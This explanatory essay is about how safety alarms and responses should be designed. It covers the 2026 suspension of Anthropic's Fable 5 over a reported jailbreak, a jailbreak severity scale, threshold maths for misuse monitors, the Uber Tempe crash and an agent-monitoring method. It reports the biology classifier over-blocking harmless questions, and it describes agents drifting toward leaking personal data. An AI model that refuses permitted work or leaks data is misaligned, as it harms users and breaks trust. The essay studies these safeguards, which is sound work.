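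Amazon's report was the alarm and the government was the responder, but the government could not change the model. It had to pass the alarm on to Anthropic, and the two sides disagree about what it told the company. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials telephoned at 1 pm on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. Officials said they had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. The order, which arrived at 5:21 pm, used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

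Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reported, however, that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a letter can name potential users without showing that they have access or what they could do with it.

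The two sides disagreed widely about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic judged it narrow and minor, and found that weaker models already on the market could produce the same results without any bypass. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* recounts that the White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had reported the problem and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it, calling the risk not serious. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her, told Axios that the government's reaction went far beyond what was in the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking saw a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

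Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. If the suspicion was the real reason for the order, the alarm Anthropic received left out the most important information, and the company was arguing about the wrong question. The public record doesn't settle whether the suspicion was the reason.

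Missing information also determined how far the shutdown reached. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It treated every user of unknown nationality as covered by the order, whereas Cruise's software had treated an unseen space under the car as empty. Anthropic's choice was legally cautious, but it cut off a great many people whom nobody had meant to exclude.

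Other government departments did not formally review the order before it was issued. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The government allowed some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work. Under the conditions reported by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic must look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government can reimpose the controls if the company does not meet these conditions or if circumstances change.

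### A scale for severity

Anthropic drew the lesson that developers and governments had no common way to express how bad a bypass is. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reached much the same view while the model was still offline. ("Jailbreak" is the usual word for a technique that gets past a model's safeguards.) With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale based on four criteria:

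- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational, however broad or well known the technique is. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

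The scale measures capability gain relative to existing tools, so the same behaviour can score differently at different times. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, after being jailbroken. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been serious. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

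In the June dispute, the scale would at least have shown where the two sides disagreed. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same implied that the capability gain was close to zero and the rest of the scale hardly mattered. An official who disagreed would have had to dispute that finding or give a reason for raising the level. But the scale rates a technique, and the government's letter was about who might get hold of the models, so a shared score would not have settled that question.

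Developers have an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of their own products. Gleave, who runs a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they listen to outside findings but contest their severity and set their own timetables for fixing them. CNAS would have two government bodies do the scoring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it on four axes. Three of these resemble Anthropic's criteria. The fourth, depth, covers whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. CNAS also wants the rating to determine the response, from patching the one technique, to restricting access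 to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

Any such score is also a label, and it can lose information as "side impact" did. Under a system that adds up its criteria, a jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability against one target could get the same total as one that gives beginners modest help against many. The first might call for an urgent warning to whoever runs the target, and the second for a better classifier. A responder who receives only the total can't tell which is needed, so the alarm should also include the score for each criterion.

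## Fitting the alarm threshold to the response

Even a detailed alarm needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what will happen after the alarm. The choice therefore shouldn't be left to whoever builds the detector. A 5% chance that a user is planning an attack is a good reason to look at the request again, but not to call the police.

### The threshold rule

Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the standard solution, due to Pauker and Kassirer, which weighs the benefit of treating the sick against the harm of treating the healthy. For a safety system, the calculation needs four quantities:

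- *p*, the probability that the danger is real;
- *m*, the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that follows if nobody responds to a real danger;
- *e*, the fraction of that harm that the response prevents;
- *c*, the cost of responding to a false alarm.

Doing nothing costs p × m on average. Responding costs c if the danger isn't real, and (1 − e) × m if it is, because the response prevents only part of the harm. Responding is therefore cheaper when

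(1 − p)c + p(1 − e)m < pm

which simplifies to

p > c / (c + em)

The detector supplies only p. Both c and e depend on the response, so calculating the threshold requires knowing what the response will be.

Suppose a miss causes 1,000 units of harm and each of three possible responses prevents 90% of it, so em is 900. These numbers are illustrative.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm (c) | Justified when the probability of real danger exceeds |
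|---|---|---|
| Mild, such as sending the request to a weaker model | 1 | 0.11% |
| Suspending the account | 100 | 10% |
| Reporting the user to the police | 1,000 | about 53% |

The mild response is worthwhile even if the request is almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although it is probably legitimate. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a payment earns 2% if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is not. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. The best threshold can thus vary from case to case, even with the same detector and the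 same response.

The rule assumes that responding to a real danger has no downside. That is reasonable for the mild response, which only gives an attacker a worse answer. A police report, however, takes up investigators' time whether or not the suspicion is correct. If the cost c applies in both cases, the threshold becomes c/(em), which Djulbegovic and colleagues also use for drugs with side effects. The threshold for suspension rises only from 10% to 11%, but the one for a police report rises above 100%, so with these costs the report is never justified.

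The table also compares each response only with doing nothing. If the mild response prevents 90% of the harm, a suspension that also prevents 90% adds no benefit. A suspension might prevent 95%, because the user can't just try again. It would then prevent 50 more units of harm than the mild response but cause 99 more units of harm per false alarm, so it would be the better choice only if the probability that the alarm is correct were above 99/(99 + 50), or about 66%.

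### When almost every request is harmless

A detector with excellent test scores can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if real danger is rare enough. Suppose that an AI service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. That gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so

P(harmful | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

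This is well above the 0.11% that the mild response needs. Applied to every alarm, the mild response costs 9,999 units and prevents 85,500 units of harm. Suspending every flagged account would prevent the same harm but cost 999,900 units, and reporting every flagged user to the police would cost ten times as much as suspension. Suspension would be justified only if the detector still caught 95% of harmful requests while raising false alarms on fewer than about one in 1,170 harmless requests. For police reports, the limit is about one in 11,700.

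Tests of detectors can hide this problem because they contain so much misuse. In one part of the benchmark from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), 582 of the 1,165 conversations are harmful. The detector in the example would be right in about 99% of its alarms there. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because it changes with the share of harmful cases. Instead, they report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. That is a fair way to compare monitors, but flagging 10% of harmless requests would produce far too many false alarms for the imagined service. If the monitor caught 95% of the harmful requests, just under 0.1% of its alarms would be right, which is too few to justify even the mild response.

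A detector's scores need a similar correction. If developers train a detector on data that is half harmful, a score of 99% is right only for that mixture. Elkan shows how to convert the score to a new base rate, which in this case means multiplying its odds by the odds that a request to the service is harmful. A score of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, and the service receives 1 harmful request for every 9,999 harmless ones. Multiplying 99 by 1/9,999 gives odds of about 0.0099, so a request that scores 99% has about a 1% chance of being harmful. The conversion assumes that only the proportions have changed and that harmful requests still look like those in the training data, but attackers have good reason to make theirs look different.

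The 0.94% is an average over all the alarms, and some requests will score much higher. A service can therefore use one detector for several responses if it sets a separate threshold for each and the responder receives the score. Some companies, such as OpenAI, already apply different standards to different actions, with one for banning a user and another for telling the police.

Repeated alarms about the same user can also raise the probability of real misuse. If a second alarm were independent of the first, it would raise the probability from 0.94% to about 47%, enough to justify suspending the user rather than doing nothing. But a biology teacher may set off the detector every day for the same innocent reason, and then a second alarm barely changes the probability.

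OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.6 suited this kind of weak evidence. If an account had recently sent many requests that looked risky, the service could temporarily run extra automated checks on everything from that account. The user had to wait longer, but OpenAI told users that a notice about the checks did not by itself mean they had broken its rules. The checks only slightly inconvenienced innocent users, and they gave the company more evidence before it did anything harsher.

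### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic combined a very sensitive detector with a mild response when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company had found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and feared that someone might use it to develop a biological weapon. Harmless and dangerous work can also look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

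Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier blocked clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests that could serve harmful or harmless purposes, and a safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice of the switch. In terms of the rule, Anthropic considered m potentially catastrophic and kept c low by having the weaker model answer.

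At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure covers every topic and all the classifiers, including those for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, so it gives little idea of what biologists experienced. An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of 15 on virology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject give only rough rates, but the differences between subjects are large. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gave "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were.

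The response also depended on how somebody reached the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's apps switched to the weaker model automatically, whereas the programming interface for developers refused the request unless they had set up a fallback. The anonymous test received the harsher response, an error message that could halt a larger automated job. A false alarm was therefore much more disruptive for some developers than for somebody chatting in the app. Under the rule, the two responses would have different thresholds, or both groups would get the mild response by default.

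In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier to tell requests apart more accurately. It first rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from those rules. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses, whereas a better detector can reduce both. Anthropic attributes the change to better discrimination and checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement gives no miss rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin.

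Since the update, Fable 5 has answered many more everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still often fall back to another model, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research. Verified life-science organisations can apply for looser safeguards. The rule supports this exception, because these organisations presumably make fewer harmful requests relative to their total, and each wrongly blocked request does them more harm.

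Whether an alarm justifies the response depends on the fallback model as well as the classifier. The system card had defined the fallback in the apps as the most recent Opus model, so each Opus release could change the response while the detector stayed the same. A stronger fallback gives innocent users better answers, which lowers c, but it may also give an attacker more help, which lowers e. If e fell from 0.9 to 0.1 in the earlier example, the threshold for the mild response would rise from 0.11% to 0.99%, and an alarm that is right 0.94% of the time would no longer justify it.

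Anthropic has dealt with this by choosing the fallback model by topic. Biology requests to Fable now fall back to Opus 5, which the company considers less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry it most. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the newer Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology and so has classifiers similar to Fable's. Dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5 also fall back to Opus 5.

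### Changing one side and not the other

A threshold that suits one response can be badly wrong for another. Suppose the imagined service chooses its threshold for the mild response, and a year later a different team decides to suspend every account that sets off an alarm. The detector and its test results are unchanged, but a net benefit of about 75,500 units per million requests has become a net loss of about 914,000.

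Anthropic has added one small consequence to its biology alarms. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, it now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology and two other categories, which Anthropic chose because they had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026.

It is right to check the error rate before adding a penalty, but a low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alarms point to real danger, because that also depends on how many users are dangerous. Anthropic also counts an alarm as false only if the classifier isn't meant to cover the content. A classifier that blocks a harmless vaccine researcher's question about virology has therefore worked as intended. The false-alarm rate could be very low even if nearly everybody whose request was blocked had good intentions. That hardly matters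 if the penalty is a small charge, but it would matter a great deal if somebody later used the same alarms to suspend accounts.

The opposite mistake is to change the detector without telling the responder. Suppose the service's detector team lowers the threshold, so that the detector catches 99% of harmful requests but raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. The team can report a better catch rate, and the mild response still looks justified because about 0.2% of alarms are right, which is above the 0.11% minimum. But the change catches only four more harmful requests and adds 39,996 false alarms, so responding to the extra alarms does 39,996 units of harm to prevent 3,600. A responder who knows only that the overall share of correct alarms is still above 0.11% would not notice this.

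If the team instead removes 85% of the false alarms and catches just as much misuse, about 6% of alarms are correct. A responder who has learned to treat almost all alarms as false may now take them too lightly. But 6% is still too low to justify suspension, and a responder who hears "85% fewer false alarms" could act too harshly.

Developers who use a model through an outside company may have no say in when the detector changes. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and on its own developer platform on 6 August, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to offer the new version later. For a time, the same refusal from the same model could mean different things depending on where a developer had bought access. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so a model's name and version aren't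 enough to interpret an alarm. The alarm should also include the detector's version and threshold.

A threshold should sometimes change because the danger has changed. Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than Fable 5, so a missed detection could do more harm, and Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it. The company still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. The choice of response can also affect the detector. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that limits hidden from users could be narrower because visible ones must withstand probing.

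### Can anyone measure the costs?

The rule may seem to offer false precision, because nobody knows how many wrongful suspensions are as bad as one biological attack. There is some support for this objection in the history of medicine, where Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not widely used the threshold model, largely because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they applied.

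But leaving the costs unstated doesn't keep them out of the decision. Any threshold t amounts to a judgement that

em / c = (1 − t) / t

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of treating patients whose risk of disease is 5% or more. This threshold implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating somebody unnecessarily. A team that suspends accounts at 50%, because that sounds like "more likely than not", has decided, perhaps without realizing it, that a wrongful suspension is exactly as bad as the harm a correct one prevents.

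Common performance measures contain the same hidden judgement. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, show that choosing the detector with the highest accuracy assumes that misses and false alarms are equally bad. They used an AI model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy made up more than half of the measures that researchers used to judge yes-or-no classifiers.

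Rough estimates are often enough, because only the ratio of the harms matters. In the example, there are about 105 false alarms for every true one, so a response is worthwhile if it prevents more than 105 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. The mild response is worthwhile as long as a miss does more than about 117 units of harm, so the estimate of 1,000 could be eight times too high without changing the decision. Suspension would be worthwhile only if a miss did nearly 12 times the estimated harm. A team that can't agree whether a miss does 500 or 5,000 units of harm can still agree on both decisions.

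Writing the figures down also lets other people challenge them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for a system that drafts replies to customers, assuming that a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs 42 cents. If catching an error prevents all the damage, these costs give a threshold of about 0.8%. According to the paper, the cheapest way to monitor the system depends on the ratio of the two costs and how often errors occur.

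Disagreement about values is harder to deal with than missing data. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says the ratio of harms is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. Flores and colleagues recommend judging a classifier over a range of plausible ratios when people disagree, which helps with choosing a detector. But a service still has to pick a threshold, and the people who pick it don't usually bear all the harm from false alarms. The company bears some of it when customers leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of its interventions. But other harm, such as a student losing an evening's work to a false alarm, may never show up in the company's figures.

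The objection is most serious for catastrophes, where m is enormous and unknown. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a response that prevents more than 9,999 times as much harm as a false alarm causes is worth applying to every request, without a detector. Anthropic's launch policy for biology came close to this. But a large enough m would justify almost any response over doing nothing, including suspending everyone who asks about viruses. It is therefore essential to ask how much more harm a harsh response would prevent than a milder one.

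When the consequences are this uncertain, there is also a good case for starting with a response that is easy to reverse. Anthropic was able to narrow its classifier after two months, and until then the users it wrongly blocked received answers from a weaker model, at least in the apps. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back until the classifier was more precise, which the company estimates would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

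## Whether the response can finish in time

The threshold rule treats e, the fraction of the harm that a response prevents, as a fixed number. But when harm unfolds over time, e shrinks as the alarm gets later. Eventually it reaches zero, and even the right response to a correct alarm prevents none of the harm.

### The time budget

A response prevents the harm only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(settle) < t(harm)

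The terms on the left are the times it takes to notice the danger, choose a response, carry it out and reach a safe state. The term on the right is the time the harm takes to arrive. Designers can easily forget the last two terms on the left. The F-16 whose pilot had passed out was losing more than 900 feet of altitude a second on average, and it had to roll its wings level before it could pull up.

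For a braking robot, it is easier to keep the budget in metres, because slowing down also postpones the collision. A robot that moves at speed v, takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a needs

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at its full speed of 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops in 1 m. A delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage adds 0.6 m, for a total of 1.6 m. If the robot also waits 2 seconds for a remote reviewer to confirm the danger, it travels another 4 m and needs 5.6 m to stop. A robot that can see obstacles only 4 m ahead therefore can't wait for a reviewer before braking from full speed, however good the reviewer is. The wait could be even longer if the reviewer has a queue.

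The robot could brake to 0.5 m/s as soon as the detector raises the alarm, and stop completely only if the reviewer confirms the danger 2 seconds later. It would then need about 2.2 m in total to stop. A false alarm would only slow it down briefly.

### How a Simplex system decides when to switch

The Simplex architecture builds the time budget into the alarm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) sets out the logic. The same robot heading towards a wall illustrates it. Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 m/s, its fallback is to brake as above, and its decision module checks the situation every 0.1 seconds.

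1. The *admissible* states are those that break no safety limit. For the robot, that means any state in which it hasn't hit the wall. This is a weak condition: Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour still meets it.
2. The *recoverable* states are those from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. At 2 m/s, the robot must be at least 1.6 m from the wall.
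3. The decision module can't intervene between checks, so it needs a margin for one control period. It assumes that the main controller does the worst it can in that time, which here means driving straight at the wall for 0.1 seconds and covering 0.2 m.
4. The module switches to the fallback when the robot is less than 1.8 m from the wall.
5. It switches back only when there is a wider margin, worth several control periods. With three periods, a robot at full speed would need 2.2 m.

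Let h measure how far the system is inside the recoverable region, and let λ be the most h could fall in one control period. The module switches to the fallback when h < λ and back when h > mλ, where m > 1. Without the wider margin for switching back, control could pass back and forth many times a second.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) instead use a *dwell time*, a minimum period that the fallback must stay in control. They explain that rapid switching can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable alone. A dwell time also lets new information arrive before the machine carries on. The Cruise car left almost no time for this because it moved again 0.05 seconds after it stopped.

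The alarm boundary in this example depends almost entirely on the fallback. If engineers replace the brakes with gentler ones that slow the robot at 1 m/s², perhaps to keep a tall load from toppling, the robot needs 2.6 m to stop and the boundary should move from 1.8 m to 2.8 m. With the old boundary, the robot would hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s, even though the unchanged detector would still pass its old tests. Stronger brakes cause a milder problem. At 4 m/s², the boundary should be 1.3 m, so the old detector intervenes half a metre too early and interrupts work unnecessarily.

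A team can reduce unnecessary alarms by improving the response. Mehmood and colleagues design their fallback to move the system towards safer states as quickly as possible, which shrinks the safety margin and leaves the main controller in charge more often.

Other moving machines also reduce the margin. In Mehmood and colleagues' method for groups of robots, each robot's module allows for the worst its neighbours could do before the next check. Two of the example robots heading straight for each other would need 3.6 m between them. Responsibility for keeping them apart is split equally between the two robots, so the proof holds only if every robot follows the scheme.

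### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and it reported no faults during the trip. The timeline below comes from the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

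| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicts that the object will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Predicts that it will stay still or drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicts that it will stay still, then that it will ride along the next lane |
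| 1.5 | Unknown object | Finds it partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Finds it fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around it; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Every time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, this was mainly a failure of detection.

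The alarm that followed could hardly have helped. The software classified a situation as an emergency only when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, and it was not permitted to exceed either limit. When the alarm went off, braking within those limits could therefore no longer prevent the crash unless something else changed, such as the pedestrian stepping aside. A Simplex decision module would switch to the fallback early enough for it to succeed.

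The limit on how fast the braking could build up was especially harmful. At 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact to stop in time.

The software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over in the meantime. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in a system under development. But the car covered nearly 19 metres during the pause, and a system that includes one has to raise its alarm a second earlier. In this case, the alarm would have had to come about 3.2 seconds before the impact, when the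 software was still alternating between "vehicle" and "unknown object".

After the pause, the software braked as hard as its limits permitted only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, so it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed from 39 mph to 20. By the same rough calculation, braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. If the braking could also have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

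Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, yet the car gave her no alert when the suppression began. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

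An earlier alert might not have been enough. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned the operator that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have been quicker in an obvious emergency, but 1.2 seconds is very little time to look up, understand the scene and brake, so the plan could work only if the operator was already watching.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 cases, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are optimistic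 because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a crossing dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber stopped using action suppression, the one-second pause before braking, and let the car brake to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This is weak evidence that the pause had been unnecessary, because Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph and had changed much else. Uber also ran the crash's sensor data through its newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Most of the time gained came from better detection and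 prediction, since dropping the pause could save only one second.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, had relayed Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, and stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final investigation corrected both points. The software could brake hard in some emergencies, but only after waiting a second, and only if braking could prevent the collision. It did alert the operator, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The final report also moved the moment of recognition from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had said that she was using neither of her phones before the crash, but the streaming service's records showed otherwise.

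The correction changes the remedy, because even full braking within the software's limits would have come too late to stop the car. The alarm had to come earlier, and switching on the brakes would not have been enough.

### Keeping a fallback open while a slow model thinks

Large AI models can recognise odd situations that a simple detector would misjudge, but they may take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) presented AESOP, an early method for fitting that delay into the time a robot has to respond.

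AESOP first uses a fast detector. A language model turns a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning, and the detector compares this embedding with those from the robot's ordinary experience. If the scene is too unfamiliar, the detector raises an alarm and a slower model starts to reason about whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use.

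Meanwhile, the robot keeps moving. Its planner computes a path to each fallback and requires all the paths to be identical for as long as the slow model may need to answer. The robot follows this shared stretch, so it can still reach whichever fallback the model selects. Suppose the robot from the earlier example can either stop in its lane or turn into an empty bay 3 m ahead, and the model needs 2 seconds to answer. At 2 m/s, the robot would pass the bay before the answer came. The planner would therefore slow it to below 1.5 m/s on average, and somewhat further if it has to brake for the turn.

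The method needs an upper limit on the model's thinking time. If the model takes longer, the robot may lose one of its options and will need a default. The method also needs a fallback that is still feasible when the alarm goes off, which is the same problem as in Tempe. Planning does not help if the fast detector detects the danger too late.

In AESOP, the robot consults the slow model only after an alarm. Dong and colleagues describe more recent evaluations, from 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level commands to robots directly. They also found that the share of robotics papers in which a general-purpose AI agent operates the robot rose from about 1% early in the year to 4.5% in October. A model's delay can now affect ordinary driving and gripping as well as the response to an alarm.

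Safety checks add delay. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that this delay can make a correct decision useless when a robot has only milliseconds to act. They also describe models that produce a whole sequence of movements from one look at the scene, which makes the motion smoother but means the robot reconsiders less often. If a robot moving at 2 m/s carried out a one-second sequence without checking, it could travel 2 m before it reacted to something new, so a separate detector has to be able to interrupt the sequence.

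Before their delivery robot sets out, Jäger and colleagues do the slow work of calculating where each of several fallbacks could recover under various conditions. While the robot is driving, the decision module combines the stored results that fit the current conditions, and it can switch between fallbacks, for example to recover faster. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A robot moving at 2 m/s would travel less than a centimetre during even the slowest decision. However, the module can rely only on fallbacks and conditions analysed in advance, whereas AESOP's slow model can reason about a scene that nobody expected.

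### Warning a software agent some steps ahead

A software agent also has a time budget, though it is more natural to count it in steps than seconds. Suppose somebody asks an agent to summarise customer feedback for a team. The agent reads the customer records, saves some notes and emails them. Each step looks reasonable alone, but if the notes contain personal details, the email leaks them and nobody can undo the leak.

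In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict such a violation. After each step, their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read sensitive data is at "mild", and one that has also sent something irreversibly over the network is at "violated".

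From recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how likely an agent is to move from each level to each other level in one step. They treat the levels as a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current level. An agent at "mild" stays there 74% of the time, rises to "elevated" 13% of the time and jumps straight to "violated" the other 13%. From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The probability that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore

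0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Within five steps, the probability is about 46%. These figures are averages over all tasks, and they vary widely by kind of task. In research and communication tasks, the five-step probability from "mild" is 85%, while in system administration and debugging it is below 5% from any level. The monitor therefore uses separate estimates for each kind of task and raises an alarm when the predicted probability crosses a threshold.

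Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 simulated runs by agents based on Claude Sonnet. It caught 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the others (4 of 34). An AI judge that assessed each step separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Giving the judge the three most recent actions raised its catch rate to 57.9% but its false alarms to 47.1%. The judge took more than half a second per step, while the monitor took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

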